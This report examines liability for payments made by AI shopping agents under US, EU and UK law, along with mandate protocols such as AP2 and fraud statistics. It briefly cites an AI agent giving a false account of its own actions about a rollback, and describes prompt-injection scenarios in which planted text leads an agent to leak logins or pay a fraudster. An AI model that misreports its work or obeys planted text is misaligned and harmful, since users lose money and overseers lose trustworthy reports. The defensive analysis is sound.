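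The contract between the user and the bank therefore matters more under PSD2 than under Regulation E. If the contract treats any payment made with the agent's token as consent, the bank can argue that the user in version B consented to the $900 booking. If the contract records a limit of $300 per booking, the payment exceeds what the user consented to and is unauthorized. PSD2 has no equivalent of the US exception for someone who is given an access device and exceeds the permission that came with it.

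The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on a ruling of October 15, explains that a bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The case involved a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. Under the ruling, a bank may delay a refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports them to the national authority. It can try to recover the money from the customer afterward, but it must then prove gross negligence.

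If planted text led an agent to enter the user's login on the same fake site, the case would be very similar. The bank would probably have to pay first, but it could then argue that giving the agent the login was grossly negligent, since customers have a duty to keep their credentials safe. That argument seems stronger against someone who gave a password to an unknown agent than against someone who used a service the bank had approved. If the agent had instead paid the fraudster directly, the parties would first have to settle whether the user's consent covered the payment.

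PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, as Taylor Wessing explains. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a face). An agent can't supply a face, so the user has to approve the payment or the bank has to rely on an exemption or an earlier approval. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication and the payment was unauthorized, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. This gives European banks a financial reason to keep a person in the process.

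### The new EU regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules, but it is not yet law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee backed it on May 5, 2026, by 50 votes to 2, as Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported.

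The Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), which takes the result from the Council's register. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news dispatch, reported the adoption the same day. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives November 5 instead. It also reports that the committee approved the regulation on December 1 and that Parliament's calendar lists the final vote for December 14. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before the fall of 2028.

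The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps consent as the test and adds that a payment is not authorized if a third party initiates or changes it without the user's consent. In version B, the user could argue that the AI provider did this when its agent booked a $900 room. The bank could reply that the agent met the requirements for consent that the user had agreed to. That reply is weaker under the compromise text, because a record of strong authentication does not necessarily prove that the payer authorized the payment.

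#### The AI provider as a payment firm

The outcome may depend on whether the AI provider counts as a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that starts payments from accounts held at other banks. Ashurst raises this question under the current rules, and the new regulation keeps the category. Under the compromise text, such a firm needs the user's consent, and the bank is not allowed to check that consent itself. If a payment goes wrong, the user can always claim from the bank, and the bank and the firm then divide the loss according to which part of the payment each controlled. Counting as a payment initiation service would give the AI provider a formal role in the payment chain, which it lacks under the US rules.

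However, the category was not designed for agents that shop. A payment initiation service may not modify the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. This rule is easy to apply when the user has chosen a €280 room and only needs the service to send the money, but much harder when the user has asked the service to choose the hotel and the price.

#### Limits and refunds

Banks will have to let users set a maximum amount for each means of payment, per transaction or over a period such as a week. They must refuse any payment that would exceed it. A user who set a €300 limit for the means of payment the agent uses would be protected from the €900 booking, whatever the agent's instructions. An increase requested online or by phone requires strong authentication and takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default, so an agent under a fraudster's control could not raise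 the limit and empty the account within minutes.

A user ordinarily bears at most €50 of the loss from an unauthorized payment, but can lose more if they were grossly negligent. The compromise text describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping login details next to a card where others can easily find them. Under the same text, banks are to consider how new and complex the fraud was, which should help early victims of prompt injection.

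In another respect, the regulation is less generous to customers than the court's October ruling. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence may investigate before refunding, and has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. Under this rule, the Polish customer could have had to wait about three weeks.

The regulation also requires refunds for some payments that victims made themselves. A bank must refund a transfer that went to the wrong payee because the bank failed to check properly whether the name matched the account number. It must also refund consumers when a fraudster impersonated their bank through channels such as its phone number or email address. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes the refund right as covering payment scams in general, which goes further than the text. A payment to a fake hotel would qualify only if the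 bank's name check had failed. The legislators considered a general right to refunds for fraud too expensive for banks and feared that customers would become less careful. But they ask courts to consider whether manipulation affected a payer's consent. This gives the user in version C an argument, although the provision was written for cases where a person is manipulated, and here the fraudster manipulated an agent.

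### The UK

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented PSD2, so whether a payment is authorized again depends on the user's consent, and the user ordinarily bears at most £35 of the loss from an unauthorized payment. The new EU regulation will not apply in the UK. A separate British scheme reimburses many people who are tricked into making bank transfers, but none of its rules were written for agents.

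According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether agents' payments require new rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized transactions. The government's plan for AI in financial services also describes uncertainty about these matters as a barrier to adoption. Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* predicts new rules on consent, because regulators designed strong authentication for payments that people start themselves.

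Until then, payment companies have to decide for themselves which agents to accept. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says they must work out how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure its payments match the payer's instructions. In version B, a British bank would not know about the $300 limit.

### Who bears the loss

The table covers an agent that runs on the AI provider's servers and a user who discovers the problem after the payment. It assumes that the hotel gives no voluntary refund and nobody catches the fraudster. "Bank" includes a card issuer, which may be able to pass the loss to the merchant's side through a chargeback. The entries are readings of the general rules, since no court ruling on an AI agent supports any of them.

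| Regime | A: $280, nonrefundable | B: $900 | C: fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | User | Probably the user; the bank for later payments once it has notice | Probably the bank if the agent leaked the credential; unclear if the agent paid the fraudster |
| US credit card (Regulation Z) | User, unless a dispute over acceptance or delivery succeeds | Probably the user; the bank for later payments once it has notice | Probably the bank |
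| US business account (Article 4A) | Business | Business, unless the bank ignored an agreed limit | Business, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure |
| EU, now (PSD2) | User | Depends on the consent agreed with the bank | Probably the bank if the agent leaked the credential, unless it proves gross negligence; otherwise unclear |
| EU, new regulation (not yet law) | User | Unclear; the bank if it ignored the user's spending limit | Same as now, but the bank may investigate before refunding |
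| UK, now | User | Depends on the consent agreed with the bank | Similar to PSD2; the separate scheme may cover some bank transfers |

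## Proving what the agent was told to do

Under the EU rules now in force, the user in version B may recover the $900 by showing that the limit agreed with the bank was $300. But the bank often has no record of the user's limit, because the instruction is in a conversation on the AI provider's servers. Panelists at a Clearing House conference in November examined how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

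The law firm FBT Gibbons lists five records that could decide a dispute over an agent's purchase. Usually no single party has all of them.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it would show in version A |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | AI provider | A request for a refundable room under $300 |
| The agent's permissions when it paid | AI provider | A $300 limit |
| What the agent did, and why | AI provider | Whether it opened the page with the cancellation terms |
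| The merchant's terms at that moment | Merchant | "Nonrefundable," next to the order button |
| The payment authorization | Banks and card network | $280 to a hotel, approved |

The payment authorization is often the most complete of these records, but it doesn't include the cancellation terms. The hotel may change its terms after the booking, so a copy of its website from the day of the dispute is weak evidence of the terms at booking. A log of the pages the agent opened is good evidence. The agent's explanation of its choice is weaker, because agents can make false statements, as the Replit agent did about the rollback.

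### What a signed mandate contains

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of mandates, in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Version 0.2, released at the same time, supports purchases made while the user is away.

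The first version of AP2 had three documents. The intent mandate recorded the user's conditions for a purchase to be made in their absence. The cart mandate recorded the exact purchase that a user had approved in person. The payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Version 0.2 has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which authorizes one particular purchase. The open checkout mandate replaces the intent mandate, and the closed one replaces the cart mandate. If the user is away, a hotel booking would go as follows:

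1. The agent drafts the open mandates from its conversation with the user. Ordinary software, not an AI model, displays them, and the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan.
2. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel sends back a signed offer.
3. The agent fills in the closed mandates for that offer and signs them with its own key.
4. The user's wallet, or another company that supplies the card token, checks the payment mandates and releases the token if they pass.
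5. The hotel checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment.
6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

| Field | Mandate | In the hotel errand |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Open checkout | Hotels or booking sites the agent may use |
| Line items | Open checkout | Acceptable rooms, by product code, and how many |
| Amount range | Open payment | At most 30,000 cents |
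| Allowed payees and payment instruments | Open payment | Who may receive the money, and from which card |
| Execution date | Open payment | Days on which the agent may pay |
| Recurrence and budget | Open payment | Only for repeat purchases |
| Reference | Open payment | A link to the open checkout mandate |
| Agent's key and expiry time | Both open mandates | Only this agent can use them, for a limited time |
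| Checkout and its hash | Closed checkout | The hotel's signed offer and a fingerprint of it |
| Transaction ID, payee, amount, instrument | Closed payment | The same fingerprint, the hotel, 28,000 cents, the user's card |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a document. If the hotel later changed "free cancellation" to "nonrefundable" in its copy of the offer, the fingerprint would no longer match the original. Both closed mandates carry the same hash, so a payment company can confirm that the payment belongs to that offer without reading it.

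AP2 allows two ways of signing for the user. The user's wallet can sign with a credential from an outside issuer that merchants and payment companies trust. Or the AI provider can sign with its own key after its software shows the user the terms. That signature proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. It may be enough for a hotel deciding whether to take a booking, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider.

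### The same mandate before and after payment

If the agent in version B tries to book the $900 room, the company that supplies the token has to compare the price with the $300 limit and refuse. The mandate then works as a spending limit that the agent cannot edit.

If the company skips this check and the payment goes through, the same documents can show what went wrong. A reviewer recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and matches the receipts to the mandates. The reviewer can then see the $300 limit, the $900 price and the name of the processor that accepted the payment. The first version of AP2 lists such a mismatch as the main evidence that an agent made a purchase the user had not approved. If the user had approved the $900 room on screen, the signed record would be evidence against them.

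Proof of the limit does not settle who pays. AP2's first version describes its list of evidence as a guide and leaves liability to each payment network. In the US, a debit card user could prove the $300 limit and still lose under Regulation E's access-device exception. The same proof helps the user more under PSD2 if the user's contract with the bank treats the mandate as the form of consent.

In version C, a list of allowed merchants would stop the payment to the fraudster. A user who lets the agent book any hotel loses that protection, because a fraudster can also sign an offer. The $300 limit still caps the loss. AP2's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treat every agent as a possible attacker, so they require ordinary code to run all the checks.

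To avoid paying twice after a crash, the rules also bar an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The language model must not be able to alter the receipts.

These protections depend on adoption. Agents still place most orders through stores' ordinary web pages, which generally have no step for checking a mandate. A wallet could enforce the $300 limit on such an order, but the hotel would not check the room against the user's terms.

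### How other protocols compare

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a single-use payment token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* lists the token's limits: a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The AI provider sends these limits to the merchant's payment processor. In the version documented by the payments company Adyen, the provider adds a code that lets the processor confirm who sent the request and that nobody altered it. The user does not sign the request.

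The token applies to a checkout that already exists. It stops the hotel from charging more than the maximum, but if the agent puts a $900 room in the cart and the provider sets the maximum at $900, the payment goes through. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its processor.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell genuine shopping agents from criminals' bots. The agent signs its web requests using Web Bot Auth, which AlgeriaTech describes as a cryptographic check of an agent's identity. According to Visa's announcement, the agent can also carry payment details and indicate whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The hotel couldn't learn from either of these that the user wanted a refundable room.

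Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens that tie an agent to one user, as Reiskind and colleagues explain. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced a companion system, Verifiable Intent. According to AlgeriaTech, it links the user's identity, the original instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard has given the system to the FIDO Alliance, whose chief technology officer, Kaushik, expects Verifiable Intent and AP2 to help form a common standard.

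| Protocol | Who signs or issues | What it fixes in advance | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User's wallet or AI provider, then the agent; the merchant signs its offer | Merchants, items, amount, payment dates | Merchant, token supplier, network, processor |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | AI provider requests it; processor issues it | One merchant, one checkout, maximum amount, expiry | Processor |
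| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent | The agent's identity | Merchant |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard issues the token | Which user the agent acts for; the instructions, if Verifiable Intent is in use | Mastercard, plus companies that adopt Verifiable Intent |

### What the card networks now require

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to April 18. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets users place orders through AI agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance.

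A company that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but users can still sue it if its agent exceeds their instructions. Goodwin advises companies to record what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. It considers a voice prompt or a ticked box insufficient.

Visa has also changed the evidence merchants can use to contest fraud claims. Its Compelling Evidence 3.0 rules let a merchant link a disputed online payment to earlier purchases by the same customer that nobody reported as fraud. RapidCents, a payments company, says updated rules apply to disputes processed from October 24, 2026, under condition 10.4, which covers fraud in online and other remote sales. Since April, merchants have been able to share this evidence with banks through Visa's Order Insight service, which is meant to clear up confusion before a customer disputes a charge.

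This evidence helps a hotel when a returning guest falsely says that someone else used the card. It is less useful in version B, where the customer is genuine and the question is whether the agent exceeded its instructions. A history of earlier bookings could defeat the user's fraud claim without anyone checking the $300 limit. It may also be harder to link the booking to earlier purchases by the customer's device or internet address, because an agent may book from the AI provider's computers.

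### When the signed terms are incomplete

Version A can pass every standard check in AP2. The room costs less than $300, the hotel is on the list and the payment date is allowed. None of the standard limits covers refundability. The date limit applies to the payment date, not the travel dates, so the flights in Wagman's example could also pass despite being for the wrong weekend. The mandates would then be evidence for the hotel, because they show a booking within the signed terms.

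The user did ask for a refundable room. The agent dropped that condition when it turned the conversation into a mandate, and the user approved the draft without noticing. There are several ways to put the condition back:

- If the hotel sells refundable and nonrefundable rooms under separate product codes, the mandate can list only the refundable ones. However, the agent has to know those codes before the user signs.
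- Developers can define a new limit, such as "refundable until the day before arrival," with an exact test for it. Under AP2, a hotel whose software does not recognize a limit must treat it as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the booking directly. The new limit would therefore protect users from the first day, but it would also interrupt them at every hotel that had not adopted it.
- The mandate can include the request in plain language. AP2's first version had room for refundability and for the agent's understanding of the user's request, but version 0.2 defines no standard field for either. A sentence can express more than a list of limits, but a hotel's software cannot check it as reliably as a price.

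Goodwin's example of a flight with a one-hour connection is harder, because the user never mentioned connections. A field for minimum connection time would prevent that short connection, but it would not stop another agent from booking a return flight from a different airport. Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove an agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. The original conversation would at least reveal the mistake in version A, but even a perfect record of the flight booking would not settle what the user should have been able to expect.

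#### Who should interpret silence

One answer is to read the instruction literally and let the agent decide anything the user left open. This gives merchants certainty, but it makes the user responsible for listing every way a trip could go wrong. Goodwin notes that the user could instead argue that the instruction implicitly required a ticket that was usable in practice.

The merchant could also ask the user what they want. In an example from AP2's first version, a user wants two concert tickets for under $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The merchant has three seating options that fit, and it can ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest pair without asking. Merchants know their products well, but they want to complete the sale, and a question gives the customer a chance to decide not to buy.

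The AI provider is usually better placed to spot the problem, since its agent has the conversation and can read the merchant's terms. It could adopt default rules such as Wagman's "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Wagman also warns that a provider that earns fees or advertising money from merchants would have a conflict of interest when its agent decides what the user's instructions left open.

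Whether a user's silence counts as permission probably depends on what the user left out. Almost every traveler expects to be able to make a connection, so an agent should check with the user before booking one they might miss. But silence should count as permission on matters of taste, such as the choice between two similar seats, because otherwise users could reject almost any purchase they disliked.

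### Privacy and control of the records

The full conversation is often the best evidence of what a user wanted, but it may contain much more than the instruction. If a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room near a cancer clinic, the log that proves they asked for a refundable room can also reveal their illness.

AP2 limits how much each company learns. The hotel receives the checkout mandate, and the payment companies receive the payment mandate. The agent must reveal only the details needed for each check and hide the rest behind hashes. The $300 limit is in the payment mandate, so a hotel offering a $280 room need not learn that the user would have paid more. A hotel that processes its own payments could still see the limit.

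Hashes could protect the conversation too. A mandate could include a hash of the user's instruction, and the user could reveal the text only if a dispute arose. AP2 has no standard field for this, and it would work only if someone kept the original text.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies should keep mandates or how to retrieve them. It names the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate, so a bank handling a dispute may have to ask one of them for it.

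FBT Gibbons expects the party with the better record to control how others understand the dispute. In version A, the AI provider holds the best evidence of its own agent's mistake and has little reason to volunteer it. If the provider deletes conversations after two weeks and the user discovers the problem in the third, the evidence will already be gone. Giving the user a signed copy of the instruction at the start would remove much of the provider's advantage. Courts could also presume against a provider that fails to produce a record it should have kept, although that would encourage providers to keep everything, including the mention of the clinic.

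## What dispute and fraud data show

Measuring how often AI agents go wrong requires the results of many disputes, but no public dataset appears to separate disputes over purchases by AI agents. The main official statistics sort losses by how the money left the account. The US Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report published every two years, divides debit card fraud into lost or stolen cards, counterfeit cards, remote purchases and other fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, separates payments that criminals make from payments that they trick victims into making. Neither report has a category for purchases made by the customer's own software.

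The three hotel mistakes would fall under different card-network reason codes. An issuer might file version A as a canceled booking, version B as fraud in a remote sale, and version C as services not received. Each would then look like thousands of disputes that involved no agent.

Agents also make too few purchases to noticeably change the dispute totals. If agents made 0.05% of purchases, roughly their share of Stripe's holiday volume, and those purchases led to disputes at the ordinary rate, about 53,000 of Visa's 106 million disputes in 2025 would have involved an agent. At ten times that rate, the total would still rise by less than half a percent.

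The card networks could produce better figures, since some tokens already identify the agent that made a payment, but an ordinary card number typed into a store's web page doesn't show that an agent entered it. For now, the available evidence covers purchases and transfers made by people.

### Chargebacks and cardholder misuse

The most widely quoted global figures on chargebacks, most of them forecasts, come from Mastercard, which sells dispute services, and its research partner Datos Insights. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks report* (2025) predicted 261 million chargebacks in 2025 and 324 million in 2028, and Mastercard has since projected 286 million for 2026. From the same research, Murphy (2025) reported a total chargeback value of $33.79 billion for 2025, and Tearsheet's *With chargeback volume set to hit 324 million in 2028* reported $41.69 billion for 2028. Visa's figure of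 106 million is firmer than any of these because it is a count of actual disputes, but it covers only one network.

The forecasts do not fit well with the accompanying survey. They imply an average chargeback of about $129 ($33.79 billion divided by 261 million), but Mastercard says the highest average for any industry surveyed was $120, in travel and hospitality. The two figures may cover different merchants. Datos Insights interviewed midsized and large merchants in the US, the UK, Brazil and Australia, and a quarter of them had more than a million chargebacks a year, so the survey is a poor guide to small hotels.

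Estimates of misuse by cardholders are weaker still. According to Mastercard's *2025 global chargebacks outlook*, merchants identify 45% of their chargebacks as fraudulent. TechRadar's *Businesses globally are set to lose $15 billion in 2025* presents the $15 billion loss from fraudulent chargebacks as a separate estimate, but it is probably the same estimate expressed in dollars, because 45% of $33.79 billion in chargebacks is $15.2 billion. Both numbers would then depend on the opinion of merchants, who lose money when a cardholder wins a dispute and usually cannot tell whether the cardholder is lying or mistaken.

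Agents will probably make it even harder to tell mistaken fraud claims from dishonest ones. Suppose a user forgets asking an agent to watch for a hotel deal, sees an unfamiliar $280 charge and reports it as fraud. The hotel has a real customer, a valid card and a reserved room, so it will probably count the claim as misuse. A dishonest user who regrets the trip could send the bank the same complaint.

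None of these figures measures how often merchants win the disputes they contest. Even a reliable win rate would be easy to misread, because merchants choose which disputes to contest. A hotel that contests 20 of 100 chargebacks and wins 12 has a win rate of 60%, but it has reversed only 12% of its chargebacks.

### Who absorbs fraud losses

The Federal Reserve collects better data on fraud losses from debit card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. Multiplying each party's share of the losses by the overall fraud rate gives that party's loss per $10,000 of cardholder spending.

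| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | $4.66 (59.8%) | $4.99 (28.3%) |
| Merchants | $2.99 (38.3%) | $8.80 (49.9%) |
| Cardholders | About $0.14 (under 2%) | $3.84 (21.8%) |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.63 |

Issuers' losses hardly changed relative to spending, while merchants' losses nearly tripled. Much of that increase comes from the growth of online shopping, where merchants have long borne most of the fraud losses. In 2023, they bore 65.1% of losses from remote purchases. Agents buy remotely, so if banks and networks treat a disputed agent purchase as ordinary card fraud, the merchant is the most likely party to pay.

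The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, neither federal nor card network rules on consumer protection changed between 2011 and 2021. The bank suggests that more cardholders may have reported fraud late, or that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, but it has no data to test either idea. Consumers' share of the losses can therefore grow even when their legal rights stay the same.

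Cardholders bore 56.3% of fraud losses on prepaid cards, a larger share than on other types of card. Some agents also spend from a balance that the user has loaded in advance, but the figure does not apply directly to them, because most prepaid fraud involved lost or stolen cards and an agent cannot lose a physical card.

In Europe, the type of payment makes a large difference to who bears fraud losses. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish a joint fraud report on the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For 2024, the ECB put losses at €2.2 billion on credit transfers, up 16% in a year, and at €1.329 billion on cards, up 29%. Users bore about 85% of the losses on transfers. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) links this to scams in which the user technically authorized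 the payment. Users' share of card losses varied widely and exceeded half in some countries.

The same report gives the value of fraudulent payments separately from losses. That value reached €4.2 billion, including €2.5 billion in transfers, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*.

### Cash machines in the US and Britain

Loss shares show who pays, but not whether making someone pay improves prevention. The best-known argument that it does comes from the security engineer Ross Anderson, who compared cash-machine fraud in the US and Britain in the 1990s. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks tended to insist their systems could not be at fault, which left customers to prove otherwise without access to the banks' records.

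In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson traced many disputed withdrawals to mundane causes, such as dishonest bank staff, cards stolen from the mail and badly run procedures. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), he concluded that US banks had suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security. He attributed the difference to liability, which gave US banks a reason to find out how they were losing money, while British banks could reject complaints and had grown careless.

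In 1994, a British court convicted John Munden, a police constable, of attempted fraud after he disputed several withdrawals from his account at the Halifax building society. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let the defense's expert examine its computer systems.

Anderson's comparison of two countries is historical, not a controlled test. It draws on individual cases, so it has no figures from before and after a change in the rule. The countries also differed in their banking systems and policing, which could explain some of the gap.

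### The 2015 shift to chip cards

The US card networks came closer to a test when they changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud. Before October 1, 2015, the issuer generally bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a store. From that date, the merchant bore it if the issuer had put a chip in the genuine card but the merchant had no chip reader. The issuer remained liable if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. Gas stations had until October 2020.

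According to the Kansas City Fed, the share of in-person card payments (excluding prepaid cards) made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The effect on fraud was much less clear. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, calculated fraud rates for debit networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, and for those that traditionally used PINs, such as Star and NYCE. Her *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) extended the figures to 2023. The table gives fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending.

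| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, signature networks | $9.00 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Counterfeit, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 | $2.20 |
| Lost or stolen, signature networks | $1.60 | $4.50 | $4.80 |
| Lost or stolen, PIN networks | $1.10 | About $1.60 | About $2.20 |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to $6.60 in 2017 but was above its 2015 level in 2021. That rise is surprising because chips make a card very hard to copy. On the PIN networks, counterfeit fraud rose at first and then fell by more than half.

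Criminals seem to have found a way around the chip. They use hidden devices to copy the magnetic stripe, then make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may read the stripe instead. The Kansas City Fed thinks this may explain part of the increase between 2017 and 2021.

Fraud also depended on how cards were secured. Many other countries required a PIN with the chip, but Visa and Mastercard let American cardholders sign instead, then stopped requiring a signature in 2018. This left little to stop a thief from using a stolen card. In 2023, in-person fraud on the American signature networks was $14.20 per $10,000 of debit spending, compared with $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area for credit and debit cards together.

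The evidence that the shift redistributed losses is stronger than the evidence that it reduced them. By 2021, merchants were losing $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person spending on the signature networks and issuers were losing $4.30, even though most merchants had installed the new terminals. Counterfeit fraud might have grown much faster without the shift, but the data are not enough to determine whether it would have. They also cover only debit cards from large issuers, and Hayashi had to estimate how spending was split between in-person and remote sales.

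The rule left cardholders' liability unchanged, so it offers no evidence on whether refunds make consumers careless, but it offers some on whether fraud moves elsewhere. The Federal Reserve says that card fraud moved from stores to remote sales after chips arrived. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the fraud rate on remote sales rose gradually over the decade, without the immediate surge seen in many other countries. The rate is measured per dollar of remote spending, so the growth of online shopping alone cannot explain the rise. But a gradual rise could have many causes, so it is weak evidence that criminals moved because of the chip.

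### Britain's refunds for scam victims

In October 2024, Britain made payment firms refund people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received the money must cover half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover international payments, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes over the quality or terms of a purchase.

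Many large banks had already joined a voluntary refund scheme. In 2023, its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at most other firms. Banks that received the stolen money had generally paid nothing, whether or not the victim's bank belonged to the scheme. The duty to cover half of each refund therefore gave every firm a new reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

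The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the main rule, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the first year with the last nine months of 2023, before firms had seen the final rules. After adjusting for seasonal variation, it found that the value of scams was 21% (£73 million a year) lower.

| Measure | Before | After |
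|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |

In most cases, the rule changed who paid but did not recover the money. Victims' banks got back only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund. The two payment firms absorbed the rest, which stayed with the fraudsters.

#### Whether the rule caused the fall

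Several pieces of evidence suggest that the rule contributed. One firm outside the voluntary scheme told Frontier Economics that its new exposure had led its chief executive to review its defenses. It then introduced machine-learning models and holds on risky payments. Fraud rates also fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most. Among receiving firms, the five with the highest fraud rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%.

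That pattern isn't conclusive, partly because a firm with an unusually high fraud rate in one period will often be closer to the average in the next, even if nothing changes. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. During the same period, banks were extending a service that checks whether a payee's name matches the account number. The PSR attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, but Frontier Economics says only that the policy was at least part of the cause.

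However, fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case a comparison with 2023 understates the rule's benefit. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded a 62% rise in attempted scams at nine British institutions in 2025.

The banks' figures seem to contradict the evaluation, mainly because the two count scams at different times. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports, using UK Finance data, that scam losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. UK Finance says of reimbursement that "it is not stopping the fraud." Investment scams account for about two-thirds of the increase. Their victims may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims counted in 2025 concern payments made before the rule.

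This explanation will weaken over time. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that scam losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. A claim that a bank closed that spring after an 18-month delay would date from about when the rule began. Either delays are longer for the largest scams, or some of the early improvement has faded.

#### Carelessness and displaced fraud

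So far there is little sign that customers who expect a refund check less carefully before paying, which is the moral hazard that critics of refunds worry about. According to the PSR (2026), firms rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier Economics found that firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam.

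Both figures count only what a bank can prove, and several firms said the standard of care was hard to apply. One firm used it to refuse more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. A more basic problem is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. The policy could not have made the rest careless, so the British experience has barely tested the theory.

Displacement is more plausible. Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in two years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, although that growth began well before the rule. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed fraudsters were changing their methods.

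A shift to international scams could cancel most of the gain. Payment firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had probably not yet reported and subtracted £39 million, assuming the rule had caused the entire rise in international scams. The result ranged from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. These figures exclude the distress of being deceived, which a refund does not remove.

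### What carries over to agents

Businesses facing new liability changed their practices in both the chip shift and the British scheme. Merchants bought terminals, and receiving banks began to watch incoming payments more closely. An AI provider that had to pay for its agent's mistakes would probably change its practices too. But the damaged chips show that a good check does little if it is easy to get around. An agent can similarly bypass a mandate by ordering through a store's ordinary web page.

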